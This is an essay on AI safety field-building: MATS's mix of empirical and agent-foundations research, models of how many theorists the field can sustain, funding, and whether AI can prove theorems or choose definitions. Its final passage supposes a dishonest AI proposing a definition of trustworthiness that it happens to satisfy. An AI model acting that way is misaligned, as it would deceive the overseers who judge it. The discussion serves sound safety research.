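Nanda refuses to say publicly when he expects powerful AI. He thinks it could come very soon, or in 10 to 20 years, or much later, and that the field should put a lot of its effort into preparing for the earliest case. Preparing for that case favors experiments, but he would also put some effort into work that takes five years or more to produce results, and he thinks people should plan for the possibility that alignment needs completely different approaches.

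### Are company safety teams good places to learn?

In 2024, a critic questioned why MATS fellows were most interested in working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and acknowledged his bias, replied that these companies' safety teams are better places for early-career researchers to learn technical skills, especially engineering. He added that some research requires direct access to the most advanced models, and he was skeptical of inexperienced researchers starting their own organizations.

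People inside a company also learn what makes a safety method useful. For example, a monitor that flags harmful requests must not go off often during ordinary use, and academic papers often don't check this. A newcomer who learns these requirements early may choose better problems later.

The critic answered that the companies are already very popular and can pay for top researchers, so sending them more people does less good than filling posts elsewhere. The critic wanted those people to go into AI policy, so rejecting company demand as a guide doesn't necessarily mean favoring theory.

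### 10,000 interpretability researchers and 10 in agent foundations

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who favors theory, objected that *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* treated what employers wanted as if it were what the problem required. Kidd replied that MATS was only describing the available jobs and grants, and MATS changed the title to make this clearer.

Benson-Tilsen also argued that employers' wishes are informative only to the extent that employers know how to make progress. Benson-Tilsen's impression was that a few years earlier, nearly all experts would have agreed that their own alignment plans wouldn't work and that the field had no settled paradigm. If that was still true, newcomers might do more good by trying new approaches than by helping with existing plans. One of the study's main contributors drew the opposite conclusion from the field's immaturity, arguing that so many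 competing ideas left a lot of dry scientific work to do. Who is right depends on whether researchers can use experiments on current models to distinguish good ideas from bad ones.

A commenter who agreed with Benson-Tilsen described a hypothetical field with 10,000 researchers in mechanistic interpretability and 10 in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, grants and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, and almost all the researchers would probably call it the most promising direction. MATS could meet this demand perfectly without learning whether the ratio made sense.

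A simple formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the number of vacancies in an area depends on its size n and on how promising it is, q. Its share of all vacancies is then

share = n·q / (sum of n·q over all areas)

If agent foundations and empirical research are equally promising, agent foundations gets 10 of the 10,010 vacancies, or 0.1%. If agent foundations is ten times as promising, its share rises to only about 1%. A program that followed demand would then send about 99% of newcomers to the less promising area, even though demand had responded to the difference in promise.

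The commenter also described how such an imbalance could grow. Fast results that are easy to judge make an area look productive, which attracts money and people and so leads to more results. Commercial incentives can strengthen this cycle. The commenter wanted MATS to try to correct the imbalance but admitted that this wouldn't be easy.

Benson-Tilsen proposed paying talented newcomers to work on the core problems for about three years with little evaluation. Kidd thought this sounded like a PhD, and doubted that money would be enough without mentors, support and useful feedback. Benson-Tilsen replied that professors want publications, and guessed that only one or two of about a dozen on one list of AI safety supervisors would happily support a truly exploratory student. One fellowship for PhD students asked for a technical specification of the research, which students can't write before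 they have the idea. Nanda was more positive about PhDs in 2025. He didn't do one himself, but thinks they are often better than industry jobs for people who want to start new research agendas, because many supervisors give students a lot of freedom.

Another commenter defended experiments by arguing that perhaps only 100 to 1,000 people worked on interpretability full-time, so many hard questions might have gone unstudied because nobody had got to them yet. Benson-Tilsen thought that language models are not minds, so experiments on them give feedback about the wrong thing, and that theorists should examine the minds they have access to, mainly their own. The commenter didn't trust introspection and suspected that their underlying disagreement was about how closely today's models resemble the more powerful systems to come. If the resemblance is close, following the demand for empirical researchers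 looks much more reasonable.

### Wentworth on easy problems

John Wentworth, a former MATS mentor, made a harsher criticism in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He compared most AI safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

The essay follows two imaginary newcomers who join a program such as MATS. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. After a few months, she realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue so that a person can judge between them. He produces small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Helping humanity survive has little effect on who stays because it is hard to measure whether work like Bob's does so.

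Differences in retention compound quickly under this kind of selection. Suppose 100 people start on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, and each year 80% of those on easy problems continue, compared with 20% of those on hard ones. After three years, about 51 people remain on the easy problems and one on the hard ones. The result would be the same even if only the hard problems mattered.

Wentworth adds that companies have a reason to favor theories of safety that let them keep building more powerful AI. He also thinks newcomers tend to avoid a hard problem when they see no way to start, and then find reasons to work on an easier one. To prevent this, he would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and give them a community mostly separate from the current field. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. He and MATS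 largely agree that a program of a few months can't turn a typical graduate into a theorist.

In the essay, Wentworth explains how a field could end up working on the wrong problems, but he doesn't try to show that AI safety has done so. He refers readers elsewhere for that argument and acknowledges that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones.

The strongest replies address this gap. In a review written about a year later, one reader argued that much of what Wentworth condemns is a sensible preference for problems people can solve, and accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS fellows. Leo Gao (leogao) had earlier pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people still do good work. If so, a large amount of weak research doesn't prove that AI safety is failing.

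Another commenter said that researchers at organizations such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center are smart and care about the main problem, so they would notice if their work obviously couldn't help. This is some evidence against flinching, but weaker evidence against selection, since people who stay in an area usually believe in it.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organize ILIAD, the theory conference that the essay praises, so his reply is harder for Wentworth to dismiss. He shared some of the concerns about where the field was going but thought blanket dismissals were silly. He considered research on debate vitally important, and thought demonstrations of dangerous behavior probably influenced policy much more than deeper science did.

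A more favorable reviewer found the description of the field insightful but questioned the remedy. The reviewer argued that researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without constantly asking whether their work solves the whole problem. That argument would count against both Wentworth's focus on the hardest problems and a program that trains people mainly for existing jobs.

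### How to tell a good signal from a crowd

Total vacancies can't settle the dispute, since both sides expect most vacancies to be in empirical work. Vacancies per existing researcher would be more informative, because this measure removes the direct effect of each area's size. But it would still reflect commercial demand and the appeal of quick results.

A better sign would be people leaving a large area when its results disappoint. This has partly happened with interpretability, whose share at MATS fell by about half in the year after winter 2023–24. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda has been more pessimistic since mid-2024 about the ambitious version of interpretability, fully understanding models' inner workings, and does less basic science. If people simply followed the crowd, interpretability would hardly have shrunk so fast, since it was the largest area.

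But most of those places went to oversight and control, so this shows only that the field can move people between kinds of experiments. No large empirical area has similarly lost places to agent foundations. That could mean agent foundations does not merit them, or that the people who choose mentors rarely understand the subject well enough to judge.

Researchers could also test their methods by predicting, before a new model appears, which results will still hold for it. Repeated success would be good evidence that researchers can learn about later models from experiments on current ones. If the predictions often failed, the quick feedback that attracts people to experiments would be less useful than it seems.

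Any test has to leave room for work with few visible results. Richard Ngo visited a MATS poster session and thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow, though he recognized that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months. He spent most of his own 2017 internship with Owain Evans sitting and thinking about AI safety, and produced only some blog posts. Ngo believes the internship helped him think more deeply afterward. This is one person's impression of his own career, but anyone judging the internship by the number of papers it produced would have considered it a failure.

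### Has agent foundations earned a larger share?

Agent foundations has produced theorems, but none has clearly changed how a company trains or oversees its models. Nanda said in 2025 that he couldn't see the use of MIRI's work on logical induction when he was choosing a career, and that he still couldn't. Abram Demski now uses logical inductors to study trust, so their value may depend on whether that unfinished project succeeds.

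In another 2025 discussion, a defender of interpretability had become more pessimistic about theories of alignment because alignment theorists have no superhuman AI to test their ideas on, while people who study the mathematics of machine learning can at least test theirs on real neural networks. A supporter of formal methods partly agreed, saying that a good alignment theory should work on deep learning as soon as the theory comes out, and thought a few lines of work had partly achieved this, including Wentworth's and singular learning theory. By this standard, the most promising theory is close to experiments, and some of it is not agent foundations.

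Agent foundations may also have a worse reputation than its results deserve. A reply under *The Field of AI Alignment* argues that many people concluded any similar approach was doomed when MIRI essentially declared defeat, even though the broad goals of agent foundations are still essential to any serious attempt at alignment. MIRI's loss of hope counts against the field, because MIRI's leaders knew it well. But they mainly doubted that results would come in time, which doesn't show that the results aren't needed.

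A small field will also have fewer successes than a large one, so a fair comparison would look at results per researcher and allow for how long theory takes. Nobody seems to have made one. leogao notes that even a good idea can take many tries before it works. This is a reason to be patient, but the same argument could excuse any failure. The present record is too weak to justify restoring agent foundations to the 24% of MATS mentors it had in winter 2022–23. The reason to keep some places is that experiments on current models might miss something essential.

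### How large should the hedge be?

Suppose there is a probability p that experiments will be enough to make powerful AI safe, and a probability q that only a theory of agents will do. If each extra researcher added as much as the one before, the best choice would be to put everyone in the likelier area, with no hedge. In practice, the first few researchers in an area probably achieve more per person than the hundredth. If quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles what they achieve, the best share for theory is

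theory share = q² / (p² + q²)

With p at 80% and q at 20%, this gives about 6%. If returns fall faster, so that each doubling of researchers adds the same amount, the best share is q, or 20%. Someone who thinks theory has only an even chance of arriving in time could halve q to 10%, which reduces the 6% to about 1.5%. People who agree on how likely theory is to be necessary can therefore want very different hedges.

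Kidd counted 8% of MATS fellows, or about five people, as working on agent foundations in winter 2023–24. That is twice the share of mentors under the narrow definition that winter, perhaps because he used a broader one. In winter 2027, one of 56 streams (2%) is clearly in agent foundations, while a 6% hedge would mean about three. The rest of the Theory track is only a partial substitute because much of it, like the experimental work, depends on future AI systems resembling today's.

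A program also has to consider how many theorists the field already has. Suppose a field of 1,000 researchers has 20 working on agent foundations, and the ideal number is 60. A program that trains 100 people a year and sends 6% of them into the subject would need almost seven years to close the gap, even if nobody left and the field stopped growing. Sending 20% would close it in two years, and the program could then cut back. This would work only with enough good mentors, and Kidd said in 2024 that agent foundations was especially short of them.

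The right size may also change as AI takes over more of the experimental work. Kidd has since suggested that AI agents could make theoretical ideas easier to test. Both changes would strengthen the case for training theorists. A program that waited for employers to advertise for theorists would start training them too late.

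## How much theoretical work will the field be able to do in future?

Agent foundations probably has no more than a few dozen active researchers. Whether that number grows depends largely on how many fellows stay in the subject after their program ends, and nobody has published that figure. Mathematicians and physicists who join later in their careers could make up for a shortage of trained theorists fairly quickly, but many end up studying trained networks instead of agents. AI systems can now prove major theorems, but it is less clear whether they can choose good definitions, which is much of the work in agent foundations.

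### A model of the number of theorists

The number of theorists changes in much the same way as a population. Some theorists mentor, some of their fellows become theorists too, and every year some theorists leave for other work. If N is the number this year, then

N next year = N × (1 + m·f·s − d)

Here m is the share of theorists who mentor, f is the number of fellows each mentor takes in a year, s is the share of those fellows who stay in the subject, and d is the share of theorists who leave.

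Suppose, for illustration, that the field has 40 theorists. Each year, 25% of them mentor two fellows each and 15% leave, so in the first year there are 20 fellows and six departures. If 20% of the fellows stay, four theorists join that year, and the field shrinks by 5% a year to 31 theorists after five years. If 40% stay, eight join, and the field grows by 5% a year to 51.

With these numbers, the field has to keep 30% of its fellows to stay the same size. The table shows how the result after five years changes with the two least certain figures.

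| Share of fellows who stay | 10% of theorists leave each year | 15% leave | 20% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 | 24 | 18 |
| 20% | 40 | 31 | 24 |
| 30% | 51 | 40 | 31 |
| 40% | 64 | 51 | 40 |

Growing as fast as the rest of AI safety would be much harder. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people in technical AI safety has been growing by 21% a year. If 15% of theorists leave each year, agent foundations would have to keep 72% of its fellows to match that rate. Agent foundations could easily gain researchers every year and still become a smaller part of the field.

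### Why lost mentors are slow to replace

The formula assumes that a fixed share of theorists can mentor, but a fellow who has just finished a program usually can't supervise others. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that Connectors, who link theory to experiment, often take years to develop. He also said that MATS mostly taught scientific and engineering skills and paid less attention to generating research ideas or noticing what a field is missing. Although pure theorists aren't Connectors in MATS's sense, they need the same ability to choose a problem and probably take at least as long to train.

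Suppose, again for illustration, that five of the ten mentors in the 40% example leave at once, and that nobody else is ready to mentor for four years. The remaining 35 theorists gain four recruits in the first year instead of eight, and about five of them leave. Mentors leave at the same rate as everyone else, so fewer than three of the other five are left after four years. By then the field has 28 theorists, compared with 49 if the five mentors had stayed. Fellows are just as likely to stay in the subject in both cases, but there are far fewer of them.

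A mentor who stops taking fellows has the same effect on recruitment as one who leaves the field. MATS went from four agent foundations mentors to one in the year after winter 2022–23, but at least two of those four are still doing theory. Counting only the number of theorists would therefore miss much of the harm to recruitment.

Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, gives some idea of how quickly new mentors can appear. Altair led an AI Safety Camp project in 2024, partly as an experiment in collaborating on his research. According to Dovetail's retrospective, he advertised his first fellowship that September. It lasted about three months and went well enough for him to extend it by four months. Alfred Harwood was already in Altair's group in 2024, and by September 2025 the two were recruiting fellows for a program they would lead together. That is much faster than the four years in the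 example. But it is easier to help lead an existing group than to start one, and Altair had been in the field for years before he took on fellows.

The delay matters more the longer the field has before powerful AI arrives. If that happens within two years, hardly any current fellow will have time to become a mentor, and the field will have to rely on the theorists it already has. If it takes ten years, losing a mentor now could mean losing several theorists later. Kidd thought speculative research might be critical in certain scenarios, including one in which the field has more time than he expects, which is also when a shortage of mentors would do the most harm.

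### How many theorists are there now?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* puts technical AI safety at 620 full-time equivalents in September 2025. Only eight were at agent foundations organizations: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL (which works on Vanessa Kosoy's agenda), and one at Orthogonal. MIRI's agent foundations team, which closed in 2024, had ten.

The analysis's interpretability category had 122 people, which is probably too high because it includes all 40 safety researchers counted at Anthropic, whatever they work on. Timaeus, the Alignment Research Center and Simplex, which study the mathematics of neural networks, had 14 in total. Theorists of networks therefore outnumbered theorists of agents at these organizations, as they do on MATS's Theory track.

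The count leaves out most people who work alone or at universities. One commenter said that it covers only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and the author agreed. The count does not include Abram Demski or John Wentworth, for example, so eight is too low for agent foundations as a whole.

A list of names gives a better idea of the total. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), from Arb Research, lists 20 different people under agent foundations and similar research agendas, which cover trust between agents, the concepts that different minds share, Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, and whether an AI would accept correction. It lists another eight under Sahil's work on minds that could run on many kinds of hardware.

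The true number could well be higher, since the review gives only "some names" and Arb spent about two hours on each entry. But many of these people may work on theory only part of the time. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), Altair estimated that his group had averaged two full-time equivalents that year, although he and the review named five people in it. For comparison, Arb estimated that more than 500 people align models by adjusting them during or after training.

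The example's figure of 40 theorists is therefore probably high, and the number working full-time may be closer to 20. Starting from 20, the model gives 15 theorists after five years if 20% of fellows stay and 26 if 40% stay. In the 20% case, five mentors would take ten fellows in the first year, two fellows would stay, and three theorists would leave. With so few theorists, one more fellow staying each year would be enough to hold the number steady.

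The assumptions about mentoring look reasonable. At least four of the 20 people Arb listed have supervised newcomers in a program since the start of 2025: Altair, Harwood, Demski and Michael Cohen. That is at least 20%, compared with 25% in the example. Altair and Harwood planned to lead about four to six people between them in 2025, or two or three each. Demski taught four people through AI Safety Camp. Lorxus Rapoport's 30 participants at SPAR are an exception, but they were part-time.

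### Do fellows stay in theory?

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 replied. By early to mid-2024, 49% of respondents were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

The 78% figure is too high for the model's s, because it counts people who moved from theory to experiments as having stayed. If a quarter of the 78% had remained in the same area of theory, s would be about 20%, and if half had, it would be 39%. The survey is therefore compatible with both the shrinking field and the growing one. Only 46% of alumni replied, and people who had left AI safety may have been less likely to reply. If none of the alumni who didn't reply were still in alignment, the share of all alumni still in alignment would be 36%.

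Some of the replies show how the field can lose theorists. One respondent was doing "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's team, which MIRI closed that summer. Another was studying how to break neural networks into parts, hoping that better interpretability would allow agent foundations research to start properly, and that agent foundations would then do the same for alignment. Someone with this plan may spend an entire career on interpretability while still believing in agent foundations.

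A third respondent was continuing in graduate school and applying game theory and decision theory to AI safety. Universities may be a good place for theorists because a PhD offers several years of funding. Of the 18 people MATS followed up after its spring 2024 extension, 22% were doing a PhD. Most of those who had considered independent research worried about how stable it would be, but a theorist without a university post may have few other options.

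A later survey does little to narrow the range. MATS received 123 replies in the third quarter of 2025 but did not separate theorists from other alumni. The share working at AI safety organizations is 50 to 80% or more in the survey's text, but 83 to 100% for each cohort in its table. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply. The survey also gives another reason why losing mentors matters. Asked how MATS had helped, 21 people mentioned a reference from their mentor. A newcomer whose mentor has left the field may find it harder to get a similar reference.

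### Where did the theorists of 2022–23 go?

The four agent foundations mentors of winter 2022–23 probably had about 14 fellows. Thomas Larsen is the only alumnus profiled on MATS's home page whose profile mentions any of these mentors. MATS quotes him as saying that without the program he would have been learning infra-Bayesianism by himself, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He thought he learned more than three times as fast at MATS, and he gained a much deeper understanding of the problem.

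Larsen trained under Wentworth and then Nate Soares, so MATS did not move him away from agent foundations at that point. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he continued his research at MIRI before founding the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety. He now works on forecasting and is a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. He may still influence how much theory the field does through grants, but he is no longer one of its theorists. A program could give a theorist excellent training and still lose him to other work, because understanding the problem better may persuade him that the other work is more urgent.

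Johannes Treutlein moved from theory to experiments. He trained under Evan Hubinger in summer 2022 and published a paper that proves results about forecasters whose predictions affect the outcome. He then started a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and since 2024 he has worked on alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. Hubinger's stream was not in agent foundations, so Treutlein's case is evidence about theorists in general.

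Others kept working on theory. Jeremy Gillen wrote about softer forms of optimization during the MATS program in winter 2022–23, and in 2025 he was still publishing theory, on how to detect when an AI is pursuing a flawed measure of its goal and shut it down. Altair was also once a MATS scholar. These cases can't be used to estimate the share who stay, because people who keep publishing theory are easier to find than those who stop.

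The mentors' careers give a rough idea of how many theorists leave each year. Arb still listed Wentworth and Kosoy as theorists in 2025. Soares had lost hope in the subject. Vivek Hebbar is harder to classify, because some of his later research was empirical. If he counts as having left, two of the four left in about three years, or 21% a year. If not, the rate is 9%. The 15% in the example is in the middle of this range, but a sample of four could easily be misleading.

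### Can the field recruit theorists late?

A field can recruit experienced mathematicians and physicists instead of training all of its theorists from the beginning. If the field of 40 that keeps only 20% of its fellows also recruited two a year, it would stay at 40. If it recruited five a year, it would have 54 theorists after five years, slightly more than if it had kept 40% of its fellows and recruited nobody.

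PIBBSS has shown that late recruitment can work. Kidd thought it had a decent record of finding experienced academics outside computer science and helping them apply their skills to AI safety. His examples were Adam Shai, Martín Soto and Gabriel Weil, who studies how tort law could make AI companies liable for the harm they cause. MATS had confirmed Shai as a mentor by July 2025, about a year after Kidd wrote this, which suggests that experienced researchers can become mentors quite fast.

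But Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, noted that Shai's ideas were already relatively mature when the program supported them. She rates ideas on a scale adapted from the one engineers use for new technology. She thought PIBBSS should take ideas from levels 1 to 3 up to levels 5 to 7, where they have some evidence behind them and can attract support elsewhere. She saw hardly any other places where people could quickly test and improve an idea at the lowest levels. A mathematician with a promising tool and no clear use for it would probably start at those levels. They may need little training in mathematics but would still need colleagues who understand the problem.

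Late recruits also tend to bring their own subjects. Shai studies trained networks, not agents in general. By 2025, Arb listed Soto among the researchers working on what it calls asymptotic guarantees, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. These researchers try to prove that a safety process would produce the right behavior in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The proofs use complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. An expert in any of these fields could contribute without first learning agent foundations.

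Arb estimates that 5 to 10 people work on asymptotic guarantees, about as many as all the agent foundations organizations combined had that September. This adds to the total amount of theoretical work, but it does much less to answer the question of when one agent should trust another, because the field can most quickly recruit experts whose methods already apply.

### Who would pay them?

Kidd observed in 2024 that the large AI safety funders had been moving away from agent foundations, so public money could make a real difference. Some public money already goes to the field. Altair's group, Dovetail, announced a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder (Dovetail, 2025). It paid for a 10-week fellowship in graduate-level mathematics that could be extended to a full-time year. The fellowship was open to anyone from enthusiastic undergraduates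 upward, and Dovetail especially wanted people based in the UK. ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute have also helped fund Kosoy's agenda, which Arb says has three employees.

Dovetail's fellows have worked on questions at the center of agent foundations. A later cohort had too many talks to fit into one day. In one of them, Santiago Cifuentes planned to extend an earlier theorem, that general agents must contain a model of the world, to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. His topic is close to the question Altair had proposed for AI Safety Camp, whether anything that reliably achieves its goals must be built like an agent.

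Temporary grants can't replace permanent posts, however. ARIA's funding was for about a year, and a fellow who learns the subject in that time still needs a way to stay in it. Universities offer longer careers, but their researchers have to publish. Clem, who led PIBBSS's 2024 fellowship, thought the lack of a venue devoted mainly to basic research on minds and agency was holding the work back. Without one, a mathematician may have to choose between a problem that matters for safety and one that will lead to a permanent job.

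### What AI can already prove

AI could also increase how much theory each person can do. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in work released on October 26, 2026. According to the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of determining whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables.

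Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input.

An AI with this ability could probably prove many of the theorems that agent foundations researchers now spend months on. Software could also do much of the proof checking, which Rapoport had little time to do for each of 30 participants. In the model, that would raise the number of fellows per mentor. Mentors would still have to teach people which theorems are worth proving, so the gain would be smaller than the time saved on proofs might suggest.

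How much AI adds overall depends on how theorists spend their time. Suppose a theorist spends a share c of it choosing questions and definitions, and AI makes everything else k times as fast. The theorist's output is then multiplied by

1 / (c + (1 − c)/k)

If theorists spend half their time choosing definitions and AI makes the rest of their work ten times as fast, each theorist would do 1.8 times as much. The 31 theorists left in the shrinking field would then do as much as 56 do now. But if definitions take up 80% of their time, each would do only 1.2 times as much, and the 31 would do as much as 38 do now, which would not quite make up for the loss of nine people.

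### Can AI choose the right definitions?

In agent foundations, a proof can be correct and still not help. By contrast, computer scientists had stated the Exponential Time Hypothesis precisely long before any AI worked on it, everyone agreed on what would count as a refutation, and a computer could check the answer.

An AI could presumably prove the simplest theorem in *Understanding Trust* quickly, and a proof checker would accept the proof. But Demski and his co-authors see little value in the theorem, because it is about an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance and so never has to rely on a decision it did not foresee. They found this weakness, which a proof checker could not have detected, by comparing the mathematics with the situation they cared about, in which people have to trust a system more capable than they are.

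Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that the right definition can change a whole field. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could answer important questions about it without further checks against the world. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered much, if any, of the theory of what computers can and can't do, because mathematical skill is not enough when nobody has yet found the right concept to apply it to.

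Altair believes that decades of living among people and intensive discussions with other researchers have taught him enough about agents to work on the theory. By the same argument, AI could also do this work. Language models have learned from far more writing about people's goals, plans and mistakes than anyone could read in a lifetime. If ordinary experience contains the information needed to define an agent, that writing may contain much of it too. An AI could also propose hundreds of definitions and work out the consequences of each, letting a theorist reject the bad ones in an afternoon.

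Some researchers have begun to use AI for this kind of conceptual work, or to test how well AI does it. In 2025, Emmett Shear published *The Frame-Dependent Mind*, and Arb lists Anthropic's model Sonnet 3.7 as its co-author. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of questions about decision problems in which one agent's choice is linked to a prediction or to what a similar agent will do. Some of the questions have an answer that every expert accepts, so researchers can grade a model on them and train it to do better. Others are about which theory of rational choice is right. Experts disagree about those, so researchers can only record the model's opinion.

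Much of agent foundations consists of questions without an agreed answer. Oesterheld's stream at MATS is trying to improve how models reason about such questions, and Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, plans to use AI heavily alongside mathematical theory. If these efforts work, AI could help with definitions as well as proofs. But measuring success would still require people who can recognize a good answer, and agent foundations has very few of them.

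### Solving and understanding

Mathematicians are having a similar argument about their own field. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that a solution is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

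The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how a single AI result can create a lot of work for people who understand the subject. As Fortnow explains, many results about how hard other problems are had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and they have now lost that support. Someone has to find out which of them still hold for other reasons.

Alignment may require less understanding of proofs than mathematics does, though. Engineers could rely on a computer-checked theorem about an AI system even if nobody could follow the proof, as long as they understood what the theorem stated and assumed. For example, a theorem about trust that assumes a fair environment would be dangerous to rely on if nobody noticed that the real environment was unfair.

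People also can't safely leave the choice of definitions to AI. A definition of trustworthiness should help people judge AI systems, including the one that proposed it. They can accept a proof from a system they don't trust, because a separate program can check it. But a dishonest or mistaken system could propose a definition that sounds sensible and that it happens to satisfy. To judge that definition, people would need years of practice with definitions that sounded just as sensible and failed.
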